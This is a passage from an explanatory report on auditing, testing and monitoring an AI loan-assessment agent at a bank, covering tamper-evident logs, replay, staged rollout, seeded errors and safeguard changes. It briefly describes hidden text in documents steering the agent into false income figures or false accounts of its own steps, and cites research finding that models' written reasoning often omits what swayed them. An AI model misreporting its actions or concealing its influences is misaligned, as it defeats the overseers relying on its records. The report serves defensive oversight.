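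A list in time order doesn't show which document supports which figure. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a paper by three IBM researchers, proposes an "Action Provenance Graph" that links prompts, plans, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and outcomes. In the loan record, an investigator could start at the 37.5% figure and follow the links back through the calculation to the payslip and credit report. The graph would also record whether a person approved, modified or denied each escalated action, so the organisation could count how often people override the agent. The researchers would also store each version of the rules that limit an agent. The paper sets out a plan for testing these ideas with 50 to 100 scenarios but contains no results.

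### Why a chat transcript is not enough

A chat transcript contains the messages between a user and a model. For this loan, it would include the task, the memo and perhaps some remarks by the model. It would probably omit the permissions, the specialist's ruling, the documents nobody opened and everything the officer did after receiving the memo. Many transcripts also contain shortened tool results, so an investigator might see that the agent opened the credit report but not what was in it that day.

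Full tool results also let the bank replay a run:

1. The harness loads the same versions of the model, settings and prompt.
2. When the model requests a tool, the harness finds the matching request in the record and returns the saved result without contacting the live system.
3. If the model makes a request that it did not make in the original run, there is no saved result to return, so the harness stops and marks the point where the runs diverged.

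Without the saved results, a replay would query the credit bureau again, which might leave another search on the applicant's record. It would also retrieve today's data, so if the second memo differed from the first, nobody could tell whether the model or the data had caused the difference.

Even with saved results, a replay may produce a different memo, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random and the supplier may have withdrawn the model version. A replay shows only what the agent tends to do with a file, so the bank has to store the original outputs as a record of what the agent produced at the time.

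### Who should write the entries

The agent shouldn't write its own audit trail. Hidden text that makes the agent report a false income could also make it report steps it never took. The harness should record the tool calls, the file store should record each document it releases, and the review screen should record what the officer opened and when.

A financial regulator has worked with industry on a design of this kind. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial institutions and technology companies. Its announcement, which Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper* (2026) reprints, calls SAFR an "industry-developed framework". It places a checkpoint between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. The agent first submits a "governance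 envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, four components then process it:

- **Agent identity** checks that the agent matches an entry in the institution's register.
- **The controls repository** supplies the rules that apply, from law, company policy or the customer's instructions.
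- **The disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- **The audit log** records every such decision, and software can add entries to it but not change old ones.

Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, quotes the paper's list of what each log entry must contain, which includes the envelope as submitted, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome with its basis, and the time taken at each stage. The paper also criticises how institutions escalate decisions today, often by an email alert or a dashboard flag with no deadline or audit record. The loan record avoids this problem for the overtime question because it shows when the agent stopped and when the specialist answered.

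Because the agent supplies the envelope, a sophisticated attack could make it submit a false but consistent account of its steps, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the traffic between systems. His company sells software that captures such traffic, but the weakness itself justifies the advice. If the envelope lists a credit check but the file store never released the credit report, the bank knows that something is wrong.

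SAFR applies only partly to the lending agent. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is aimed at agents that act on their own, not those that only produce recommendations for human review. The bank could still use the design where software sends the applicant a letter or releases money. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so the bank has no duty to use it.

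MAS has since announced a further phase for customers' own agents. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that a "know your agent" protocol will let a financial institution identify an agent, whom it represents and what authority it has. If an applicant's agent submits her loan application, the bank will need to record those details too.

### How to detect later changes

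After a complaint, someone at the bank may want to make the record look better. A hash chain can expose a change such as a manager moving the time the officer opened the file from 14:05 to 13:45, so that an eight-minute review appears to have taken 28 minutes.

A hash is a short value that software calculates from a record of any length. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash:

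*H*ₙ = hash(*E*ₙ, *H*ₙ₋₁)

*E*ₙ is the new entry and *H*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. A toy version treats each entry's time as a number, multiplies the previous hash by seven, adds the new number and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses zero as the previous hash.

| Entry | Original chain | Chain recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File opened (14:05, changed to 13:45) | 1,405 → **405** | 1,345 → **345** |
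| 2. Memo shown (14:10) | 7 × 405 + 1,410 = 4,245 → **245** | 7 × 345 + 1,410 = 3,825 → **825** |
| 3. Decision signed (14:13) | 7 × 245 + 1,413 = 3,128 → **128** | 7 × 825 + 1,413 = 7,188 → **188** |

If the manager changes only the time, an auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 345 instead of the stored 405. If the manager also replaces that hash, recalculating the second hash gives 825 instead of the stored 245. To hide the change, the manager has to recalculate every later hash.

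A manager with full control of the log can do that. The new chain is consistent and ends in 188, and nothing inside it shows that anyone altered it. But if the bank sent the original final hash, 128, to an outside auditor on the day of the decision, the auditor can see that the two values differ. The bank therefore has to store the latest hash where the people who run the log cannot rewrite it. This hash covers all earlier entries, so the auditor needs only that short value, not the applicant's documents.

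The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so a forger could easily find another entry with the same hash. The bank would use a standard function such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different records with the same SHA-256 hash.

If the bank sends the hash only at midnight, someone can rewrite the afternoon's entries before then undetected. Sending it every few minutes adds little overhead and leaves much less time for tampering. The outside copy also exposes the deletion of recent entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that looks valid.

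*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a common format for this arrangement. The organisation that operates the agent signs a record of each important action, and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the service that registers it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that its author can submit without anyone's endorsement, and it expires on 15 October 2026. A bank can adopt this division of roles, but it can't yet treat the format as a standard.

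Khan and colleagues propose attaching a cryptographic signature to every tool call and decision point. A signature shows that whoever made the entry had a particular secret key. If the manager can use the bank's key, he can also sign the altered entry, so the bank still needs an outside copy.

Signatures and hashes cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. The bank can detect some gaps by comparing separate records. For example, if the harness recorded two document requests but the file store released three documents, either an entry is missing or the agent bypassed the harness.

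### Stated reasons as evidence

The reasoning that many models write before they answer can leave out something that influenced the answer, so an investigator can't assume it shows what caused a recommendation. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

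Those models date from early 2025. Newer ones may disclose more, although Wang's 2026 audit experiment found a similar gap in newer models, which seldom mentioned in their final explanations the person whose challenge had led them to change an estimate. Khan and colleagues want to sign and store an agent's intermediate reasoning so that a hospital could reconstruct how its agent reached a diagnosis. But the stored reasoning might not describe what drove the diagnosis, since a signature would prove only that the model produced the text.

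The bank can test a suspected cause by replaying the run with one fact changed. If an investigator suspects that an applicant's neighbourhood affected the recommendation on a borderline file, she can run the agent 20 times with the real address and 20 times with one in a wealthier area, leaving everything else the same. If the agent recommends refusal 12 times with the real address and 4 times with the other, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, whatever reasons the memos give. This test requires the saved tool results, and it works best while the supplier still offers the same model version.

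People's explanations can also leave out the agent. In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, only 15% mentioned it when they justified their choices. The loan record therefore includes the officer's first view, the documents she opened and the time the memo appeared. These entries show that she changed her mind within three minutes of seeing the memo, but they can't show that the memo persuaded her. She might also have phoned the car lender, and the bank's software would have no record of the call unless she entered it herself.

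### Access, reading and retention

The audit trail contains a second copy of some of the bank's most sensitive data, including payslips, debts and officers' provisional opinions. The bank should encrypt the trail, let investigators open only the files assigned to them, and record who reads it. Officers' managers should not be able to browse it freely, since it contains a minute-by-minute account of how their staff work.

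The lending agent doesn't need to read old records. If the bank uses another agent to search them, it must treat their contents as untrusted, because hidden text in last year's payslip could mislead that agent too.

Even a complete log prevents nothing if nobody checks it. Australia's government, for example, learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal only from OpenAI. At 16 entries per file, the bank will collect 16,000 entries a week, too many for a person to read. Software can raise an alert when the chain doesn't match, when an expected entry is missing or when an agent keeps requesting something outside its permissions. A person could also read 20 complete records a week. At 15 minutes each, the bank would have to provide five hours for this on top of the officers' 100 hours of review. The same entries will help the bank monitor the agent's performance after launch.

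In the EU, three articles of the AI Act set minimum duties for high-risk systems such as the lending agent:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

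The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. For the lending agent, all three duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems but not for those of lending systems. A log of start times, model versions and error codes might therefore satisfy a narrow reading of the article without allowing an investigator to reconstruct how any loan application was refused.

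The words "under its control" matter when a supplier hosts the agent. The supplier may hold the prompts and tool results while the bank holds only the memos. The bank's contract should give the bank the complete record, in a form it can still read if the supplier shuts down or deletes its copy.

If the bank deleted its records after six months, it couldn't reconstruct a decision for an applicant who complained after eleven. American rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally require a lender to keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the consumer the result. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires. The bank should set a period for each kind of record, based on how long an applicant can challenge the decision, and suspend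 deletion when a complaint arrives. It may have to keep copies of the documents for years, but it can delete technical messages about network delays after a few weeks.

Deletion can conflict with the hash chain, because removing an entry makes its hash impossible to check. The bank can avoid this by keeping personal documents outside the chain. In place of the document, each chained entry then contains a hash of the document combined with a long random value, which the bank stores with the document. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the document and the random value. The chain can still be checked, and nobody can test guesses about the applicant's income against the remaining hash. Other details in the entry might still identify her, so the chain also needs an end date.

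### Investigating the complaint

The applicant complains that her car loan ended before she applied. The bank gives the case to an investigator from outside the officer's team, who first recalculates the hash chain and compares it with the auditor's copy. The two match, so nobody has changed the entries since the day of the decision.

She next opens the saved credit report, which lists the car loan as open. A new report from the bureau doesn't list the loan. If the bank had stored only a link to the report, she might have concluded that the agent invented the debt. The agent had read the report correctly, but the bureau's data were out of date.

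But the bank had better evidence. In the list of documents, the investigator finds a letter from the car lender that confirms the final payment. The record contains no tool call for that letter, so the agent never read it. The software checks compared the memo only with the credit report, and the debts matched, so the memo looked well supported even though the file contained evidence against it.

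The officer opened the letter. She initially favored approving the loan because the car loan looked settled, but three minutes after the memo appeared, she signed a refusal that repeated the memo's main figure. The investigator asks her what changed. She may have assumed that the agent had already taken the letter into account, or she may have had a reason to doubt the letter that she never wrote down. The investigator should tell her what the record shows only after she has answered, so that it doesn't shape her memory.

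A replay can test whether the unread letter affected the agent's recommendation. The investigator runs the agent 20 times on the original material and 20 times with the letter's text added to the first tool result. If the agent recommends refusal in all 20 of the first runs and in two of the second, the missing letter very probably explains the recommendation. The two refusals also suggest that the agent sometimes gives a credit report more weight than a more recent document.

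Whatever the replay shows, repayments without the car loan would have been €597, or 24.9% of net pay, well below the 35% limit even without overtime. The bank tells the applicant that it refused her because of a debt she no longer had, offers her a new assessment and asks the credit bureau to correct its data if any error remains. It can't give her back the flat she lost, so it also has to consider compensation.

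Other applicants may have been refused loans in the same way without complaining. The bank can search its records for refusals where the applicant supplied a document that the agent never opened with a tool call. If it finds 90 from the past year and each takes 20 minutes to reassess, reviewing them all will take 30 hours. The bank also adds a check that compares the list of supplied documents with the tool calls and lists any unread ones at the top of the memo.

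## Testing, launching in stages and changing safeguards

The bank's new check for unread documents changes a system that officers already rely on. It might misfire, for example by flagging every file where an applicant uploaded the same payslip twice. The bank has to test it first, just as it had to test the agent before officers saw any memos. The bank can use five stages for the agent. It should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage or back to an earlier one before it has any results to defend.

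| Stage | What the bank measures | What allows the next stage | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Flawed memos and serious errors in 300 closed applications | No serious error; few enough flawed memos for the planned review to handle | A serious error, or far more flawed memos for one group of applicants |
| Hostile and unusual cases | Forbidden actions; whether the agent stops when it should | Every access limit holds | Any forbidden action that succeeds |
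| Shadow mode | The same errors in 3,000 live applications, and false alarms from the software checks | No serious error; no more than about 40 flawed memos per 1,000 | A serious error, or results much worse than on past cases |
| Pilot | Errors officers catch, sound memos they spoil, time and complaints, against a comparison group | Fewer wrong decisions than the old process, even on a cautious estimate | A serious error that reaches an applicant; too few seeded errors caught |
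| Wider use | The same measures, branch by branch | Steady results in the branches that already use the agent | Results outside limits set in advance; a change to the model, prompt, tools or data |

Repeating the measurements at each stage follows the six cyber security agencies' advice to keep assessing an agent "against evolving threat models" as its use grows, quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. If the bank buys its agent, the contract should also reflect the stages. Mondaq's *Contracting For Effective Agentic AI Pilots* recommends distinguishing faults the supplier may fix and retest from events that pause or end the pilot.

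### Past cases and hostile cases

The bank has to restore each of the 300 closed files to its state on the day of the original decision, because a later credit report might list debts nobody could have known about at the time. It also needs a correct answer for each file. Whether the borrower repaid is a poor guide to this, since she may have defaulted because she lost her job a year after a sound memo. For income, debts and lending rules, two senior officers can work out the answer from the documents without seeing the memo.

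About 12 of the 300 memos will contain an ordinary error if the agent's usual 4% holds. The bank should define serious errors separately, such as a memo that discloses another customer's data. Suppose it finds none. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

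*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Serious errors per 1,000 files at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

*意思決定に耐えるエージェント型AIパイロットの設計法*, a guide to designing pilot projects from GitLab, which sells software agents, uses the first row to warn that an agent that succeeds 20 times out of 20 in a demonstration might still fail one time in seven.

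The bound applies only to the kinds of files in the sample. If 30 of the 300 applicants are paid by the week, finding no serious errors in their files leaves an upper bound of almost 10% on the error rate for that group. Repeating the test until the agent passes also weakens the result. An agent with a 1% rate of serious errors has about a 5% chance of passing one 300-case test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The bank should therefore develop the prompt on one set of files and keep another for the final test.

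Hostile and unusual cases test something different, so the bank should keep them separate from the 300. GitLab recommends including ambiguous requests, contradictory information and tasks that the agent must not finish by itself. The bank could test the lending agent with a payslip containing hidden instructions, two contracts with different salaries, and an application under investigation for fraud. It should run each case several times, because the agent may behave differently each time.

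GitLab treats compliance with controls as a hard gate, so an agent cannot make up for a violation by saving time. If hidden text leads the lending agent to omit a debt, the bank records the memo as flawed and improves its checks. If the text leads the agent to open another customer's file, the bank stops testing until engineers fix the access limits.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent writes memos on live applications, but officers decide without seeing them. This exposes problems that old files may not contain, such as a new employer's payslip format or a database that responds slowly on Monday mornings. Shadow mode can still affect applicants, because an agent that contacts the credit bureau itself could leave extra searches on their records.

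The bank can find many errors by comparing the two sets of recommendations. If officers make 30 errors in 1,000 files, the agent makes 40, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 68 files. If each disagreement takes 40 minutes to settle, senior officers will need about 45 hours a week. They should also reassess a random sample of files on which the agent and the officer agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

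One week gives only a rough estimate, because 40 flawed memos in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 5.4%. After four weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to between 3.4% and 4.7%.

The bank will have 3,000 cases after three weeks. If it finds no serious errors in them, and would have noticed any that occurred, it can put an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of serious errors. Software can search every memo for other customers' account numbers, but if the bank's methods detect only half of all serious errors, finding none leaves a bound of about 0.2%. Finding one serious error would raise the bound to 0.16% even with perfect detection. After fixing the cause, the bank should start a new count, because the old cases tested a different system.

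### Seeded errors and approval rates

Shadow mode cannot measure how officers respond to the memos. The approval rate, which is the share of memos that officers accept, could mislead managers about this. It is 97% in every row below.

| In 1,000 memos | Wrong memos rejected | Sound memos rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 are wrong; officers review carefully | 24 | 6 | 22 |
| 40 are wrong; officers reject 30 at random | About 1 | About 29 | About 68 |
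| 150 are wrong; officers notice only the most obvious errors | 30 | 0 | 120 |

The approval rate depends on the agent's accuracy, the share of errors that officers catch, and the share of sound memos they reject. A rise from 95% to 98% could mean that the agent has improved or that officers have stopped reading. Shadow mode measures the agent's accuracy, and reassessing rejected memos shows how many were sound. The bank needs seeded errors to measure what share of errors officers catch.

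The bank can copy closed files, change the names and insert mistakes of the kinds it found in shadow mode. Officers should know that these seeded files exist but not which ones they are, and software must block any letter or payment that a decision on one would trigger. The software checks flag 70% of real errors, so to match that share, 35 of 50 seeded errors should be in flagged memos and 15 in unflagged ones. If officers catch 75% of the errors in flagged memos and 30% of the others, as assumed in the plan for dividing their time, they should find about 31.

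Suppose they find 30. The catch rate is 60%, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for it:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.60, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. At 46%, between 21 and 22 of the agent's 40 weekly errors would remain. If officers also introduce errors into six sound memos, the bank makes about 28 wrong decisions a week, compared with 30 before. It can therefore go ahead even on the cautious estimate, but the margin is small. Using four times as many seeded errors would roughly halve the width of the interval.

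Officers should encounter five of these errors a week for about ten weeks. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. An afternoon test in which half the memos are wrong would therefore probably overstate how well officers catch errors in their normal work. Adding five errors a week raises the share of wrong memos only from 4% to about 4.5%.

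The results apply to the officers as a group. An officer who is shown three seeded errors and misses two may be no less careful than her colleagues, so managers should not rank people on such small numbers.

### A pilot with a comparison group

The pilot is the first stage in which memos influence real decisions. The bank randomly chooses which officers receive memos, and the others work as before. If it randomized files instead, the same officer could learn from the memos and apply the lesson to files without them, which would make the memos' effect harder to measure.

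If the old process produces 30 wrong decisions per 1,000 files and the new one 22, the bank needs about 6,200 files in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if officers differ greatly. The two groups could process that many in 13 weeks, but reassessing all 12,400 files at 40 minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Reassessing 600 from each group would take 800 hours, but would reliably detect only a much larger difference, such as an increase from 30 wrong decisions per 1,000 files to 64.

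The bank can therefore use the reassessed sample to look for serious deterioration, and use shadow mode, seeded errors and reviews of overridden memos to estimate smaller effects. It can also compare, for every file, measures that are easier to collect, including waiting times, complaints and successful appeals.

Penda Health, a health provider in Kenya, has run a pilot of this kind at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 of them, in which clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

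Penda also learned that it had to do more than install the software. At first, clinicians in both groups left a red signal unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, although those without the tool could not see the signal. After coaching and regular feedback, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. The tool had much less freedom than the lending agent, and OpenAI staff took part in the research. However, the trial measured clinicians' decisions, not just their satisfaction with the advice.

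Banks have published less about the quality of decisions. McKinsey's *Agentic AI will shake up banking, shrinking global profit pools* reports that early uses of agents reduced manual workloads by 30% to 50%. That could be a large benefit, but workloads would also fall if officers signed every memo without reading it.

### Wider use, monitoring and a working fallback

After the pilot, the bank extends the agent one branch at a time, so that it can compare branches and limit the effect of a problem. It can already track how many memos the software checks flag each week. If the checks normally flag 200 of 1,000 memos, and the flags are independent, the number should almost always stay between about 162 and 238 unless something has changed. The bank should investigate any number outside that range, because a higher one might mean that the agent has deteriorated and a lower one that a check has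 stopped working. Real files vary more than this calculation assumes, so the bank should adjust the limits to its own records.

Seeded errors continue at five a week. Officers also decide 15 files a week unaided, and these files show whether the agent is still as accurate as it was in shadow mode. Dave Erickson of Elastic, which sells monitoring software, told MeriTalk that agencies should measure results against an established ground truth. Without that comparison, a dashboard can show how much work the agent is doing but not whether the work is correct.

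A system can also get worse without being changed. The medical records company Epic supplies a model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% when the first Covid patients arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients overall. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 because staff were receiving too many.

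A second study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), had less to do with the pandemic. It examined 38,455 earlier stays at the same hospital. The model flagged 18% of them but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. A supplier's good results elsewhere may not carry over to a hospital's own patients, whether the hospital is testing a predictive model like this one or an agent.

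If the bank switches the agent off, its fallback must handle the work. Its officers have 100 hours a week, enough for only 150 full assessments at 40 minutes each. Suppose that a fixed workflow can prepare 600 regular-salary files, and an officer needs six minutes to decide each one. Those files take 60 hours, which leaves 40 hours for full assessments of 60 harder files. The other 340 applicants have to wait. The bank must either keep more trained staff available or decide in advance which applications to postpone. It should rehearse the fallback for a full day every few months, because a procedure that works for 15 files might fail when hundreds arrive.

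Another agent may be a poor substitute. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out that a flaw in one model can affect every agent that uses it. The bank might then have to switch them all off on the same day.

Experience from child protection shows why staff need information and skills that do not depend on the software. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) doubts that human review at the end can preserve accountability for a group of systems that includes this one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more hopeful result from a field study of a period when a technical fault had distorted some scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed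 score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account as well as the score.

Oregon introduced a similar tool in 2018 and withdrew it in 2022. According to the Associated Press, officials withdrew it to reduce disparities in the state's choice of families to investigate. Hotline workers moved to a structured decision procedure, so the state could stop using the algorithm without closing the hotline.

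### When the model, prompt, tools or data change

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) observes that organisations often need to adjust agents in production every couple of days. The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a supplier may also substitute a new model, widen access to customer data or switch on features that nobody considered in the original review. It advises companies to keep the supplier's notices together with the decisions made in response.

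A bank can't run three weeks of shadow mode every couple of days, so it has to match the tests to the change. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, includes a guide to types of change and how to review them in its *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), published in August 2026 for state and local government. The playbook is for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a tool that helps residents apply for benefits. Cressman advises teams that cannot meet every recommendation to start with those most relevant to the agent's risks, record the gaps and the reasons for them, and plan how to close them.

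Agent Axiom, a practitioner's online book, ties tests to the class of change and requires formal approval for any change that affects an agent's autonomy or its ability to send data out. For the lending agent, the bank could use this scheme:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Memo layout | Seeded errors with a few officers, since layout can affect what they notice | The agent's owner |
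| Prompt | Past cases and hostile cases | The agent's owner |
| Model | All tests, including shadow mode and seeded errors | The owner and the risk department |
| Tool or permission | Hostile cases and every access limit; shadow mode if the agent gains a new source | The owner and the security department |
| New loan product or type of applicant | Past cases where they exist, then shadow mode and a pilot for that group | The owner and the risk department |
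| Less review, or a weaker check | The separate procedure for safeguards | Someone independent of the project |

Before each change, the bank saves the working version and names the person who may restore it. *Control 2.3*, an unofficial template for financial firms, recommends both steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also advises organisations to set out their requirements for managing change and how often they will monitor systems.

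Each test should compare the new version with the original as well as the previous one. If ten small changes each added two flawed memos a week, the total would rise from 40 to 60, even though no single increase would look alarming.

### Relaxing a safeguard

People often relax safeguards without treating this as a decision. Anthropic studied users of its programming agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users allow it more freedom. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study, gives a figure above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. They also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with ten sessions.

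Experienced users may therefore have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. They may also be the people for whom the agent worked well, since others could have stopped before reaching 750 sessions. The typical task also became about 25% more valuable between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Anthropic's estimate from a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions. A programmer who gives an agent more freedom can often check the result by running the code, but a loan officer may never learn that a refusal was wrong.

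Suppose the head of lending proposes to cut the review of unflagged memos from three minutes to one. In its place, new software would compare each payslip with the salary payments into the applicant's account. The change would save almost 27 of the officers' 100 hours. The bank could handle the proposal in five steps:

1. **Name the risk.** The review is there to catch the 12 wrong memos a week that the checks don't flag. It also gives the applicant a decision by a person, which the law may require, and lets officers notice new kinds of error. The software can take over only part of the first function.
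2. **Measure what the safeguard catches and costs.** At a 30% catch rate, officers find 3.6 of the 12 errors in 40 hours, or one every 11 hours. In flagged memos they find one in just under three hours. The bank should also count the sound memos that officers spoil.
3. **Run the replacement beside the existing review.** For ten weeks, half of the officers, chosen at random, keep the three-minute review. The others use the one-minute review and the new software, and a separate team repeats the three-minute review before any decision leaves the bank. Each group receives 50 seeded errors in unflagged memos.
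4. **Have someone else approve the change.** The head of lending would gain the saved hours, so the chief risk officer decides.
5. **Fix what will restore the safeguard.** The bank chooses a number before the change takes effect and gives the agent's owner the power to act on it without a meeting.

If the existing review catches 15 of its 50 seeded errors and the replacement catches 28, the gain is 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 45. The bank should still compare the kinds of error each one catches. If officers with three minutes caught four of five inconsistent employment letters and the new arrangement caught one of five, the total would hide a possible new weakness. Five letters are too few to be sure, so the bank needs to test more of them. It should also subtract the time spent on false alarms from the hours saved. If the software sends 30 more sound memos a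 week to the eighteen-minute review, reviewing them takes about nine of those hours.

The bank also needs to calculate how few catches should trigger a return to the old review. If it restores the old review when the new arrangement catches 20 or fewer of the latest 50 seeded errors, it would detect a fall in the true catch rate from 56% to 30% about 95% of the time. If the rate were still 56%, it would raise a false alarm only about 2% of the time. With a limit of 14, it would miss such a fall more than half the time. The bank must also keep the officers' 27 hours available for a while, because once it has cut those jobs it won't have the staff to carry out the old review.

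### The cost of oversight and the value of rare interventions

Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should know which risk each human checkpoint reduces. He says the bank should also gather evidence on whether the checkpoint catches problems, changes actions or only adds delay. To show how much human oversight can cost, he cites McKinsey's figures for a bank's customer-service agent, in which oversight makes up 70% to 75% of variable running costs and tokens 20% to 25%.

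McKinsey presents these figures in *Where AI agents pay off* as an observation from its own experience. They exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey also contrasts customer service with tasks such as writing code, where tokens cost far more. A lending bank therefore should not assume the same proportions apply to it.

Even an accurate percentage would be little help in judging whether the oversight is worthwhile. If oversight costs €75 and tokens €25, halving the price of tokens raises oversight's share from 75% to about 86%, although the bank spends no more on people. The two categories also overlap. *McKinsey Quarterly* notes that the expensive part of an agent's work is often the checking and repair after its first answer, so some of the token bill pays for checking too.

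In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, and the cost per customer still falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30. These figures are based on standard benchmarks rather than data from a particular bank. If they are roughly right, a bank can keep substantial oversight and still save most of the original cost.

The lending bank needs to know how much it pays for each wrong decision that review prevents. If an officer's hour costs €60 and the agent's tokens cost €2,000 a week, 100 hours of weekly review cost €6,000, or 75% of the combined cost. With careful review, the bank makes 22 wrong decisions a week instead of the 40 it would make by following every memo. It therefore pays about €333 to prevent each wrong decision, which may be cheap for a loan that somebody cannot repay. This average doesn't show the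 difference between flagged and unflagged memos, where the bank is most likely to find savings.

Pan accepts that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. A safeguard against rare, severe harm may also be worth its cost. Suppose software stops all loan payments when their total in one hour reaches ten times the usual amount. The software costs €5,000 a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a €2 million fraud that it would prevent. Its expected benefit is €20,000 a year, even though there is a 90% chance that it will stop no fraud in ten years.

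Ten years without such a fraud would therefore be weak evidence for removing the payment limit. The calculation used for the 300 test cases gives an upper bound of about 26% on the yearly chance of such a fraud. A safeguard may also be triggered rarely because it deters people. Applicants who know that the bank compares payslips with account records will probably submit fewer forgeries. The bank can still test the payment limit by sending a burst of simulated payments and checking that the software stops them.

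People could use this argument to defend any safeguard, so they should name the event, explain how the safeguard would prevent it, and give a plausible range for its probability and cost. If the fraud could cost only €100,000 and had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected benefit of preventing it would be €1,000 a year, and the bank would need another reason to spend €5,000 on the safeguard.
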